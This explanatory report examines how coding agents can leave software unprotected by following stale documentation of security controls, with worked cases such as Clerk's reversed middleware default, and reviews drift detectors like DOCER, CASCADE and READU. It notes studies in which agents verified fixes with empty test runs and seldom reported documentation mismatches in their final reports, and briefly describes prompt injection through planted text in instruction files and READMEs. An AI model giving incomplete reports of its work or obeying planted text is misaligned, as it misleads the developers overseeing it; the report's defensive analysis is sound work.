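# Coding Agents and Outdated Documentation of Security Controls

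## Background: safeguards, security APIs and coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and change software, often with little supervision. Some of the code it writes protects the software and its users, such as logins, encryption, content filters and file permissions. To write this code, the agent relies on information about how the relevant library works, much of which comes from text such as manuals, tutorials, forum answers and the project's own notes. These sources often go out of date as the software changes. An agent that follows an outdated description can produce a program that runs well but lacks a protection its owner believes it has.

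### Safeguards and security APIs

A safeguard is a part of a system that stops something harmful. An online shop, for example, has to check that visitors have signed in before it shows them their invoices. That check is a safeguard, as are the encryption on the connection and a filter that keeps abusive text out of the product reviews.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguishes authentication from authorization, which people often confuse. Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization means granting someone access to particular information. An online shop authenticates a visitor when it checks that they have signed in, and it authorizes them when it checks that the invoice they requested is theirs. If the shop checks only the sign-in, any customer can see any invoice whose number they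 can guess.

Programmers seldom write these checks from scratch. They usually use a library through its API (application programming interface), the functions and settings that the library offers to other code. A security API is one that programmers use to turn on and configure a safeguard. In Django, a Python framework for building websites, a function that produces a page is called a "view". Adding the line `@login_required` above a view sends visitors who have not signed in to the login page. The view then runs only for signed-in visitors, so the programmer can write its code on that assumption. If the programmer forgets the line, the page still loads, but the visitor may not have signed in.

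API misuse means calling an interface in a way that runs but breaks the conditions for using it safely. Django also offers its sign-in check as a class, `LoginRequiredMixin`, which must come first in the list of classes that a view inherits from. If it comes later, the program still starts, but Python may run the page's code without running the check. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2023), a review of 69 papers, describes a programmer who encrypts the connection between an app and a server but configures the app to trust every server name, so the app may send its encrypted traffic to an impostor.

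Such mistakes long predate coding agents. Mousavi and colleagues cite a study of ten thousand Android applications in which nearly 95% contained at least one misuse of a cryptography API. They attribute the general problem to complicated interfaces, poor documentation and too little security training.

### What a coding agent is, and where it learns an API

A coding agent is a language model running in a program, called the harness, that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The harness supplies the model's context (the text the model receives as input), runs its commands and enforces its permissions. It first sends the model a task, and the model returns a request, such as to open a file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model responds again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

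The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists what coding agents could do by 2026: run shell commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, use the network and push their changes to a shared repository. Many developers don't approve each step an agent takes, so a wrongly set safeguard can go through several more steps before a person looks at it.

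An agent can learn how a security API works from four places.

One source a coding agent draws on is its model's training data, the text and code the model learned from. This data ends at some date and usually covers several versions of a popular library. OWASP warns that models often suggest package versions that were current during training but have since been found vulnerable.

Another is retrieval, which means finding documents and placing them in the model's context before it answers. Web searches and lookups in a documentation service are both forms of retrieval. The results can be much newer than the training data, but a search may just as well return a page about some other version of the software. Version-matched documentation avoids this problem because it covers exactly the version installed in the project.

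Coding agents also receive instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session in a repository (a project's folder of code and its recorded history). Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, recommends filling these files with what an agent cannot safely work out from the code, such as the fact that the obvious build command produces an incomplete program. The official AGENTS.md guidance suggests security considerations as a possible subject. Because the agent receives the file every session, one outdated line can mislead it each time until someone edits the line. Kearns points out that after a directory moves, a warning about its old location is worse than no warning.

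Finally, the agent learns from files it reads during the session: the project's code, settings and tests, and, if the agent looks there, the source code of the installed library. Only that source code is sure to match the installed version, because it is the installed version. Comments and manuals in the same folders can become outdated as easily as a web page.

The harness delivers these sources to the model in different ways. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI both insert the instruction file into a user message, where it has the standing of an instruction. The model receives the project's code only when the agent opens a file, and then as tool output.

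### Defaults, deprecation and stale documentation

A default is what a system does when a setting is left out. A Django view is open by default, so it serves everyone unless the programmer adds a login check. Django 5.1 added `LoginRequiredMiddleware`, which reverses this default. Once a project enables it, every page requires a login except those the programmer exempts. Text written before 5.1 doesn't mention it. Defaults are awkward for both people and agents because they don't appear in the code they affect. Someone reading a view with no login check can't tell from the view alone whether the page requires a login.

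A deprecated interface still works, but its makers have told developers to stop using it. Clerk, a company whose library adds sign-in to web applications, kept a deprecated function working throughout version 5 of that library. During such a period, programs written from old tutorials still run, and nothing forces anyone to replace the tutorials.

Stale documentation was correct when written, but a later change to the software made it wrong. Documentation drift is the process by which documentation and code stop matching. Documentation that was wrong from the start is not stale. For example, Mousavi and colleagues mention an OAuth API whose manual contained insecure sample code, which misleads readers even if the software never changes. (OAuth is a standard for giving one service access to a user's account at another.) Staleness also depends on which version a project uses. A page about version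 4 of a library is wrong for a project on version 5 but still right for one that never upgraded.

It is easy to miss that an instruction file is outdated, because it phrases descriptions of the code as commands. Xu and Wu's example is "Use print() for progress messages", which looks like a rule but describes the code at the time someone wrote it. When the team changes its logging method, the description becomes false but still reads as a command. A line about a safeguard could become outdated in the same way. "New pages need no login check of their own" is sound advice in a Django project that requires a login everywhere, but it becomes dangerous once the project drops that setting.

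### Loud and silent failure

A loud failure produces an error that someone sees. A silent failure leaves the program running with the safeguard weak or absent.

If a library's makers delete a function and an agent calls it from memory, the program stops with an error that names the missing function. The agent reads the error in its next step and looks for a replacement, so its outdated knowledge causes only a short delay. If the makers instead keep the function but change a default so that a check no longer runs automatically, the agent writes the same code as before and the program still runs. In an invoicing app, for example, the pages would load as usual, but anyone with the address could open the invoices. Replacing a function can have the same effect if the new one follows a different rule, as when Clerk replaced a function that protected every page by default with one that protects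 none.

An agent can miss a failure even when the command prints an error message. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, gave agents bugs to fix in three real repositories whose instruction files were out of date. One file, in the Python analysis tool pyflow, named a test folder that the maintainers had moved in July 2026, so the documented command found no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through `tail`, a small program that keeps only the last lines, and a shell normally reports the status of the last program in such a chain. `tail` had worked, so the call counted as a success. In 19 of 40 runs with the old line, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a test run that contained no tests. It never did so when the line was corrected. The output mentioned the missing folder every time, whereas a missing sign-in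 check prints no such message. The agent eventually found the real tests in all 40 runs, so the harm here was some wasted work.

### Why ordinary tests miss an absent safeguard

Most automated tests confirm that permitted actions work. For the invoice page, the obvious test signs in as a customer, opens the page and looks for the invoice. It passes whether or not the page has a working sign-in check. A useful test has to attempt something forbidden, in this case opening the page without signing in, and confirm that the site redirects to the login page. Everyday use can also miss a failed check, because legitimate customers complain when they are turned away, but nobody using the site as intended has reason to notice that it lets everyone in.

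Developers have had little help in writing tests for forbidden behavior. Gonzalez, Rath and Mirakhorli (2020) found in *Did You Remember To Test Your Tokens?* that most security testing guides are written from the viewpoint of someone probing a finished system from outside, and that security API documentation explains how to set up a test but not what to test. They searched 100,000 randomly chosen Java projects for tests of sign-in code built on Spring Security, a popular Java framework. They found such tests in 150 projects, but 81 of those had only a test file supplied by a project generator.

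One test they reprint shows how small the difference can be. It sends a request with an invalid token (data that stands in for a password once a user has signed in), then checks that the response has the ordinary success status and that the program has recognised no user. Since the program returns the success status even when the token is invalid, a test that checked only the status would also have passed on a program that accepted the bad token.

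That evidence concerns human programmers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests coding agents on 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes the function wanted but does not mention security, and hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. These figures do not separate outdated knowledge from other causes of insecure code, but they give an idea of how much insecure code passes a functional test.

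Agents also write tests. According to OWASP, a passing test suite gives no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. For example, an agent with outdated knowledge may wrongly assume that a page is protected by default. It will then leave out the check and have no reason to write a test for it.

### Five steps from a change to an unprotected program

The path from a new release to an open invoice page has five steps.

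1. The software changes. A library's makers decide that its sign-in check will no longer run unless the programmer asks for it.
2. The documentation does not change. A tutorial, a forum answer or the shop's own instruction file still describes the protection as automatic.
3. An agent takes in the old text, during training or in the session.
4. The agent acts on it. It builds the invoice page and adds no check.
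5. Nobody notices. The page works, the tests pass, and a reviewer who learned the library from the same tutorial sees nothing wrong.

No known study follows a safeguard through all five steps. The available evidence covers one or two steps at a time, and comes variously from studies of people, models answering a single prompt, and agents working in a repository. Mehtiyev and colleagues come closest to covering all five, with agents in real repositories, but the outdated lines they studied gave a test command, a code location and a procedure for adding a component, none of which is a safeguard. Their results are still relevant to the last step. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs and identified the mismatch in their final report in only 21. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The prompt had asked only for a bug fix, so the agents were not disobeying it, but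 the outdated lines remained for the next session.

Outdated documentation can lead an agent to weaken a security control without any attacker being involved. In prompt injection, by contrast, somebody plants text for an agent to read and obey. OWASP lists bug reports, README files, changelogs and error messages among the places where such text can be hidden, and warns that an outsider may propose a malicious change to an instruction file. Planted text can cause the same damage as stale text, such as a weakened login check. But stale text comes from a colleague or the library's makers, who wrote it in good faith and were right at the time. Careful review of who edits an instruction file will therefore stop an outsider but won't catch an old line from a trusted colleague.

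One defence against planted text may make outdated text more dangerous. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a command hidden in a web page cannot redirect the agent. Xu and Wu argue that the same training gives an old line in an instruction file priority over the current code, because the code arrives as tool output. They infer this from how agents behaved when an instruction file and the code conflicted on coding conventions, and they did not test it on safeguards.

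## How documentation falls behind the code, and how the gap is detected

Most evidence on documentation drift comes from repository histories, so it shows how people, and lately agents, maintain documentation, but not how agents behave after reading it.

### Why the text stays behind

In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) propose that documentation falls behind because developers often don't know that a change they are making has made some of the text false. The usual tools don't correct this problem. Compilers and automated tests exercise code constantly, so mistakes in it are found quickly, as Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. People update documentation by hand, when they happen to think of it.

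Documentation can easily fall behind the code, as it did in glog, Google's logging library. In June 2018 a developer renamed `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE`, a name in the build scripts, to `DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE`, but the project's wiki page on installing glog on Ubuntu kept the old name. GitHub stores a wiki in a different repository from the code, so the developer could finish the rename without opening the page. The page stayed wrong until Tan and colleagues reported it, and the maintainer then deleted it.

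Even a developer who looks for affected documentation can update it incorrectly. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a commit (a recorded change) to the Linux kernel that renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`. A how-to guide used `mmap` both for the field, which was now wrong, and for the memory-mapping operation of the same name, which was still right. Replacing every `mmap` would have corrected the field name but introduced an error in the name of the operation. Sometimes the code that contradicts the documentation is in another project. The documentation of Spring Boot, a Java framework, listed common sign-in providers but left out X, and finding the omission required reading the code of Spring Security, a library that Spring Boot depends on.

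Agent instruction files can duplicate each other. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files kept them in two or more formats. When a repository had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the two files covered nearly the same topics (a median overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1) under mostly different headings (0.27). Someone who corrects "Running tests" in one file may not realize that "Test commands" in the other needs the same correction. In 62 of 386 pairs of matching sections, an agent would have behaved differently depending on which file it followed. In the location-history app Dawarich, for instance, the two files specified different JavaScript formatters. But half of the 386 pairs applied to different parts of their repository, so some of the differences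 may be deliberate. The study doesn't establish how many came from drift.

Documentation also falls behind when agents edit the code. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that agents proposed to repositories. Once an agent changed a file without documentation, that file was far less likely to gain any later. Such changes also needed a follow-up fix to the same file more often, but the data don't show why. The missing documentation may mislead the next editor, or it may just reflect hurried work.

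### How often people revise instruction files

Three studies have counted revisions, and at first sight their results disagree.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 open-source repositories. The share of files that had changed in more than one commit was 67.0% for CLAUDE.md, 59.8% for GitHub Copilot's instruction files and 59.4% for AGENTS.md. The study concludes that people treat these files as working configuration, not as documentation written once and forgotten.

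Xu and Wu, on the other hand, wrote that most instruction files are never updated. They cited *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that teams had committed 73.8% of AI configuration files once and never modified them. That figure needs some care because only 217 of the repositories contained any such file. The count also includes settings, agent definitions and packaged commands, which may need less upkeep than a description of the code. The history covers about 14 months, so a file added in the final weeks had little time to change.

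Shanto and colleagues' result is closer to the open-source one, with 40.4% of 448 files having only one recorded change. Their records come from pull requests (proposed changes) that agents submitted, so they may miss edits that maintainers made directly. These findings suggest that more than a third of instruction files in public repositories go unrevised, and that the share may be much higher in company repositories.

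None of this measures staleness directly, because an untouched file can still be right. A frequently edited file can also still contain outdated lines, since people mostly add text. In the study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, the median commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions stayed under 15 words for every type of file. Of the 100 commits they read by hand, 66 added new instructions and 32 reworded existing ones, but at most 19 removed anything. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a study by Chakrabarti of 1,867 repositories, in which instruction files grew by 226% on average over their lifetime and maintainers were less likely to delete older instructions than newer ones.

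The three outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues took from real repositories fit this pattern. They had remained unchanged through two, four and thirteen later edits to their files. Drift can be brief where maintainers are attentive. Xu and Wu found that a file for agents at Supabase, a database company, still listed React 18 for 13 days after the team had moved its dashboard to React 19. They also found that an instruction for agents to update a deleted document stayed in a file in the Codex CLI repository for 24 days. Maintainers eventually noticed both errors, so these examples can't show how long an unnoticed line lasts.

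Relatively few instruction files discuss security. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in 14.8% of the 332 files they read closely. Shanto and colleagues, whose category also includes the handling of secrets such as passwords, put the share between 21.5% and 36.3%, depending on the format. Security sections accumulate like the others. The recorded edits added 116 security headings and removed 18.

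### Searching for names that have vanished

Outdated documentation often contains names that no longer appear in the code. DOCER, a checker that Tan and colleagues built, uses this to detect outdated text in five steps.

1. Collect the project's README file and wiki pages.
2. Extract everything in them that looks like a name from the code. The checker does this with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. One pattern picks out anything between backticks, and another matches shapes such as `ArrayList<String>`.
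3. Retrieve the code as it was when someone last edited the page, and count the exact matches for each name.
4. Count the matches in the current code.
5. Flag the name if the count was at least one then and is zero now.

For glog, `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` went from one match to none, and the compiler option `fPIC` went from 21 to none. Step 3 also removes a lot of noise by ignoring words that never occurred in the code, since they were probably not code names.

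Tan and colleagues ran it in 2022 on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and on 2,279 projects belonging to Google. Of these, 3,268 completed the analysis. Among the popular projects whose documentation mentioned identifiable code, 28.9% (265 of 918) had at least one outdated reference at the time. The share was 5.4% (101 of 1,879) for Google's projects, perhaps because they tend to be much smaller. The outdated references had been wrong for an average of 4.7 years in the popular projects and 4.2 years in Google's. A search of the full history of 800 popular projects found that 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point. About 55% of the outdated references that maintainers eventually fixed were still there after a month.

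Some of the flags in these counts are wrong. Tan and colleagues checked by hand that 15 active Google projects each had an outdated reference, then reported the problem to the developers. Four projects agreed, four called the report a false alarm, and seven had not replied. In one of the false alarms, the developers had removed a build option from the source code, but people with several versions of Python installed still needed the instruction. Changelogs also cause false alarms because they name deleted functions on purpose.

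### The same search in instruction files

In June 2026 Treude and Baltes applied DOCER's patterns, unchanged, to 612 instruction files in 356 randomly chosen repositories. The patterns extracted 29,454 candidate names. Of these, 18,048 had existed in the code when the instruction file first appeared, and 230 of those had since disappeared. The 230 names were spread over 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample. One was `send_risk_lookup`, a method that a Python library's CLAUDE.md still mentioned after it was gone from the code.

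One of the two researchers then inspected 50 of the flags and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. If those 50 are typical, 64% of the 230 flags, or about 147, are genuine stale references. The 95% interval is roughly 50% to 76%, or 115 to 175 references. The 64% can't be applied to the 82 repositories, because at least half of them had only one flag and would drop out of the count if it were false, while a repository with 20 flags would almost certainly stay in. The share of repositories with a genuine vanished name is therefore probably below 23%, but the sample can't be used to estimate how far below.

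Other references went uncounted, which lowers the estimate. Treude and Baltes compared the current code with the code at the instruction file's first commit, so they missed any name added to the file later. Tan and colleagues start from the file's last edit, which can miss references that were already outdated by then. The maintainers of pyflow, for example, last edited their instruction file after the test folder had moved. A comparison starting from that edit would flag nothing, because both versions of the code lack the old folder. Searching the whole history for any earlier version that contained the name avoids this problem but takes much more computing.

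Even so, the method needs only an ordinary text search of two versions, and Treude and Baltes recommend running it automatically whenever the code changes. But most of what it catches would cause an obvious error anyway, as a call to `send_risk_lookup` would.

### A changed default leaves the name in place

Changes that cause no error are more worrying for a safeguard, and a search for names that no longer exist will almost always miss them. Version 0.22 of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, changed the default value of the `gamma` setting from `auto` to `scale`. Programs that didn't specify `gamma` kept running, but with the new value. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research, cites a case in which accuracy differed by 77 percentage points between versions.

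Suppose a tutorial contains the line "`gamma` defaults to `auto`", and the default later changes but `auto` remains a permitted value. The checker extracts both names and finds each of them in the old code and the new code. Because neither count has fallen to zero, it passes the sentence, which is now false. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that documentation can be out of date even when every name in it still matches something.

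Changes of this sort are common enough that researchers give them their own category. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024), a study of JavaScript packages, counted 203 cases in which developers had changed what happens when a value is left out. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) gives an example from lodash, a popular JavaScript library. In version 3.10.1, calling `_.sample()` with the number 3 returned three random items. In version 4.17.21, the same call ignores the number and returns one item, without raising an error. A chat-bot plugin that relied on the old behavior failed six of its tests after the upgrade, and the error messages pointed only to the test file.

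The plugin had tests for the affected feature, but a project that relies on a default safeguard may have no tests for it. The safeguard's developers can change the default as easily as lodash's developers changed a return value. Google changed the default for the content filters in its Gemini API. Some sentences about safeguards also contain no code names, so the checker would find no search terms in a sentence such as "New pages need no login check of their own".

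### Comparing a comment with the behavior of the code

To catch a changed default, a detector has to compare the meaning of the text with what the code does. Researchers have worked on this mainly for comments, the short descriptions that programmers write directly above a function.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier attempts to detect and fix outdated comments. Panthaplackel and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on past code changes to predict whether a change had made the comment above it wrong. Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models to write the updated comment. Both work "just in time", meaning at the moment of the edit, when the old and new code are both available. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen and Bui, 2025) follows the same approach with a fairly small model, which receives the edit as an ordered series of replacements, deletions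 and additions. Kiecker and colleagues consider Panthaplackel's training data unreliable because its labels came from a simple rule applied to commit histories, which often picked up corrected typos instead of real contradictions.

CASCADE runs code to find existing contradictions between comments and functions. A language model first reads only a function's comment and writes tests for the behavior the comment describes. The tool runs these tests on the real function. If any fail, the model writes a new version of the function, again from the comment, and the tool runs the same tests on that version. It reports a contradiction only if at least one test fails on the real function but passes on the new one, and no test does the reverse. The new version helps filter out bad tests, because a test based on a misreading of the comment will usually fail on both.

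One of its finds was a comment in Apache's commons-lang library that said the function `startsWithAny` ignores case, when it is case-sensitive. Every name in the comment was correct, and the code that compares the letters was several layers down in other functions. A test confirmed the error by checking whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell". A test could expose a changed default in the same way, by leaving the setting out and checking what happens.

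Kiecker and colleagues compared CASCADE with other detectors on 71 Java functions whose developers later corrected a wrong comment. DocChecker and C4RLLaMA are earlier detectors that use models trained to find wrong comments. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of wrong comments it finds.

| Detector | Precision when half the comments are wrong | Precision when one in ten is wrong | Recall |
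|---|---|---|---|
| DocChecker, line by line | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| C4RLLaMA, line by line | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked once with the whole class as context | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, at least three of four answers report a fault | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| CASCADE | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

DocChecker's high recall is not very useful because it flags nearly everything. On the balanced set, CASCADE is usually right when it flags a comment, but it finds only 15 of the 71 wrong comments. Its precision drops when wrong comments are rarer, as they presumably are in most projects. CASCADE raised 31 false alarms over 814 correct comments. At that rate, it would raise about 24 over the 639 correct comments in the more realistic mix, so only 15 of its roughly 39 alarms would be right.

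Results on real projects were similar. In the nine projects that Kiecker and colleagues list, CASCADE raised 30 true alarms, many of them minor, and 44 false ones. The researchers reported 13 contradictions to maintainers, and 10 are now fixed. All of these experiments used small models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models would probably write better tests, but these results don't indicate how much that would help.

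Asking a language model directly is simpler, but the answer depends a lot on the wording. GPT-4.1 mini caught 67% of the wrong comments when asked whether comment and code were consistent, and 54% when asked whether there was an inconsistency. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) tested seven models and found a more troubling result. The models' net gain in detection was 55 to 77 percentage points when the researchers put the fault in the comment, but only 14 to 43 points when the fault was in the code and the comment was unchanged. Drift looks like the second, harder case, since the code changes and the comment doesn't. For six of the seven models, reported confidence did not indicate whether the model had caught the conflict.

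These results concern models answering a prompt about a single function, whereas a tutorial or instruction file covers many functions and is not tied to any of them.

### Checking whole documents

READU, the tool that found the Linux and Spring Boot errors, handles documents of that kind. Each time someone commits a change, a filter discards the commit if it is unlikely to affect any documentation. Otherwise, one agent compares the documents with the repository's code, and a second compares them with outside facts, such as the source code of a library the project depends on. A further model call removes duplicate and weak alarms, and another agent drafts the correction.

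Baek and colleagues ran it on 6,000 recent commits from six large projects. It found 244 real errors with a precision of 75%, which implies around 80 false alarms. It cost less than a cent per commit. The researchers judged 217 of the drafted corrections right. They reported 66 errors to the projects, whose developers had confirmed 44 and fixed 26 by the time the paper appeared. They didn't measure recall, because nobody had a complete list of the errors in those commits.

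Catching a changed security default would require comparing the documentation with the source of the library version a project declares, and READU comes closer to this than the other detectors. However, it reports only errors that the current commit introduces. In AutoGPT, for example, it found that a README allowed a much older version of Node.js than the project required, but discarded the warning because the mismatch predated the commit. In addition, its pattern for recognising documentation covers READMEs, installation guides and documentation folders, but not an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top of a repository.

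An audit of the whole repository can find such older errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had an agent run one every month on a personal repository of notes and scripts, and tested it against 47 real outdated statements and 20 planted errors. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a single audit found about half of them on average. At least 93% of the audits' findings were correct. The true share of errors found may be lower, because an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47 statements, so the list was skewed toward errors that models notice.

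Drift was persistent in the same repository. Over six weeks, stale documentation accounted for 48 of 118 recorded agent failures, although 35 of the 48 were found on one day of auditing. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check for one form of staleness, another form turned up within one to nine days. The checks did work on the forms they were written for. In one replayed task, an agent had to add a new skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of work), and the documentation stated how many skills there were. Without the check, the number went stale again, but with it, the repository rejected the commit in every run until the number was right. This evidence comes from agents working in a real repository, but it covers only one person's project and three runs per condition.

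### Running the documentation's examples as tests

Some documentation can be tested automatically. The programming language Rust comes with a tool that runs the code examples in a library's documentation alongside the ordinary tests. If a change to a function breaks an example, the test run fails and the developer finds out before releasing the change. Kiecker and colleagues mention an early detector built on this feature, which was precise but worked for only one language.

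Like ordinary tests, documentation examples that are run as tests catch a changed default only if they check for it. An example that signs in and opens the invoice page passes both before and after the library's maintainers remove a default login check. Only an example that requests the page without signing in, and expects to be refused, would fail. The method also covers only the text that the maintainers keep with their code, so it doesn't detect outdated examples in old blog posts.

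### Warning the agent when a session starts

The remaining approach detects when the code has changed but the text hasn't, and reports this to the agent without checking whether the text is wrong.

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation built with Claude Code. The project had 34 documents for agents to consult, each covering one part of the system. At least twice, an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the combat document still listed data fields that the project had replaced, and the agent wrote code that calculated damage the old way. The code looked correct, and the error was only found in testing.

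Vasilopoulos's detector is a short program that runs at the start of each session. It has a list of which source files belong to which document, and it reads the recent commits. If someone has changed a source file without changing the matching document, it adds a warning to the agent's context. Vasilopoulos gives no figures for how often the warnings are right, and says the program only partly replaces manual upkeep, which took one to two hours a week.

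For safeguards, this crude method has an advantage over a search for names. A developer who changes a default has to edit the file that contains it, and that edit triggers the warning even if no names change. Many harmless edits will trigger it too, and an agent or a person who sees many false alarms may start to ignore them. A trivial correction to the document could also stop the warning while leaving the false sentence in place. The program reads only the project's own commits, so if the default changes inside an installed library, the only trace in those commits may be a new version number.

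## Safeguards that changed after their documentation was written

Following outdated instructions for a safeguard can leave a program unprotected, but sometimes the old instructions still work, and sometimes they fail with an error. Vendors often describe their changes in enough detail to tell which will happen. The evidence here comes mainly from Clerk, Google and the makers of Next.js. It covers the first two steps of the path, in which the software changes and the older text stays in circulation. It shows what a program would do if someone followed that text, but apart from two developers' forum questions, it does not record what people or agents did.

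### Clerk's sign-in check

Next.js is a framework for building websites in JavaScript. A project can include a "middleware" file, whose code runs on the server before Next.js produces a page. Many sites use it to check whether the visitor has signed in. A single file can guard hundreds of pages this way, so a wrong assumption about it can expose all of them.

Clerk provides a function for this file. Since 2024, it has replaced that function and then changed its advice on where to put the check.

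| Date | Change | Who can open a page if the programmer adds no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Projects use `authMiddleware()` | Signed-in visitors only, with the recommended setup |
| February 2024 | Clerk announces `clerkMiddleware()` for version 5 and deprecates the old function | Everyone, if the project uses the new function |
| October 2024 | Version 6 removes `authMiddleware()` | Everyone |
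| 2026 | Clerk deprecates `createRouteMatcher()` and recommends a check in each page | Everyone |

Clerk's *authMiddleware()*, a reference page last updated in April 2024, describes the old rule, under which Clerk protected everything except static files, Next.js's internal files, and the sign-in and sign-up pages. This applied when the programmer called the function with no options and used the recommended matcher, a pattern that decides which addresses the middleware runs for.

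Clerk's earlier default of protecting every page had an exception that a short tutorial could easily leave out. If a programmer supplied a function called `afterAuth` to handle special cases, it replaced the default protection instead of adding to it. The statement that Clerk protected every page was therefore wrong for some projects even before the default changed.

The new function protects nothing unless the programmer configures it to. Clerk explains that customers often found the old middleware logic difficult, and that the replacement is simpler and easier to combine with other middleware.

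### The old assumption applied to the new function

Suppose an agent learned the old rule and then writes code for a current version of Clerk. The difference in the middleware file is one word:

```ts
// Old function: visitors must sign in to see any ordinary page
export default authMiddleware()

// New function, same assumption: anyone can see every page
export default clerkMiddleware()
```

The agent then writes the invoice page without a check, because it assumes that the middleware has already made one:

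```tsx
// app/invoices/page.tsx
export default async function InvoicePage() {
  const invoices = await loadInvoices()
  return <InvoiceList invoices={invoices} />
}
```

`authMiddleware()` kept this page safe because Clerk turned signed-out visitors away before Next.js ran it. Under `clerkMiddleware()`, anyone who has the address can open the page if `loadInvoices()` makes no check of its own. The failure is easy to miss because the sign-in form still works and signed-in customers see what they saw before.

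The bare call is also easy to copy because Clerk uses it as the setup example on the reference page for `clerkMiddleware()`. Clerk explains directly below the example that the call leaves all routes public, but an agent that copies the code and misses this explanation will produce a program with no protected pages.

Existing projects often listed their public pages, as in `authMiddleware({ publicRoutes: ['/'] })`. Clerk's upgrade guide replaces this option with a separate function. If an agent changes only the middleware's name and leaves the list, anyone reading the file will reasonably but wrongly conclude that all other pages are private. A type checker would probably reject the leftover option, but a plain JavaScript project may not have one.

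### How an error can lead to a silent failure

Version 6 no longer contains `authMiddleware()`, so a call to it should fail with an error, but its replacement has the opposite default. In the version 6 release notes, Clerk (2024) listed the removed functions with a one-line substitute for each. It recommended `clerkMiddleware()` in place of `authMiddleware()` without mentioning the reversed default. The deprecation notice on the April 2024 reference page is just as short. An agent could read the error, find either the release notes or the deprecation notice, swap the names and see the program start again, with every page now public. The release notes link to an upgrade guide, but Clerk gives no figures on how many people or agents read it.

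The guide for version 5 does state the reversal plainly and includes code that preserves the old behavior. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```ts
const isOpen = createRouteMatcher(['/sign-in(.*)', '/sign-up(.*)'])

// Require a signed-in visitor everywhere else
export default clerkMiddleware(async (auth, req) => {
  if (!isOpen(req)) await auth.protect()
})
```

The programmer now has to exempt the sign-in page, which Clerk used to do automatically. Forgetting the exemption causes an obvious fault because the sign-in page keeps redirecting signed-out visitors to itself and nobody can sign in, whereas forgetting `auth.protect()` has no visible effect.

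Clerk's (2024) February announcement of the new function is also out of date. Its example protected a group of pages with `auth().protect()`. Eight months later, version 6 made `auth()` asynchronous and moved the check to `auth.protect()`. The February code should now fail with an error, because `auth()` returns a promise, a placeholder for a result that will arrive later, and a promise has no `protect` function.

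A half-updated version would be more worrying, because if an agent writes the new `auth.protect()` without `await`, as in the February example, JavaScript continues without waiting for the check to finish. Clerk provides a program that updates these calls in existing projects, but it can't help with code that an agent writes from memory afterwards.

### Stricter defaults are easier to notice

Clerk's default may have changed once before, from public to private. Around 2023, Kenzo asked in *Theo T3 Stack Tutorial* for help with a video course that used `withClerkMiddleware`, the predecessor of `authMiddleware()`. Kenzo thought the older function left pages public by default and the newer one made them private, but asked whether this was right, so the post is only one user's reading of the change.

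After switching to the newer function, Kenzo found that the app's requests for posts came back as "Unauthorized". The instructions predated a stricter default, and the error led Kenzo to look for an explanation. Changing from `authMiddleware()` to `clerkMiddleware()` produces no such error, because `clerkMiddleware()` doesn't block any requests by default.

### Moving the check into each page

In 2026 Clerk changed its advice again. Clerk's *Migrate away from Middleware-based auth checks* deprecates `createRouteMatcher()`, the function that sorted pages into public and private in the code above. Clerk now recommends that every page, and every other piece of server code that handles private data, make its own check:

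```tsx
export default async function InvoicePage() {
  await auth.protect()
  // load and show the invoices
}
```

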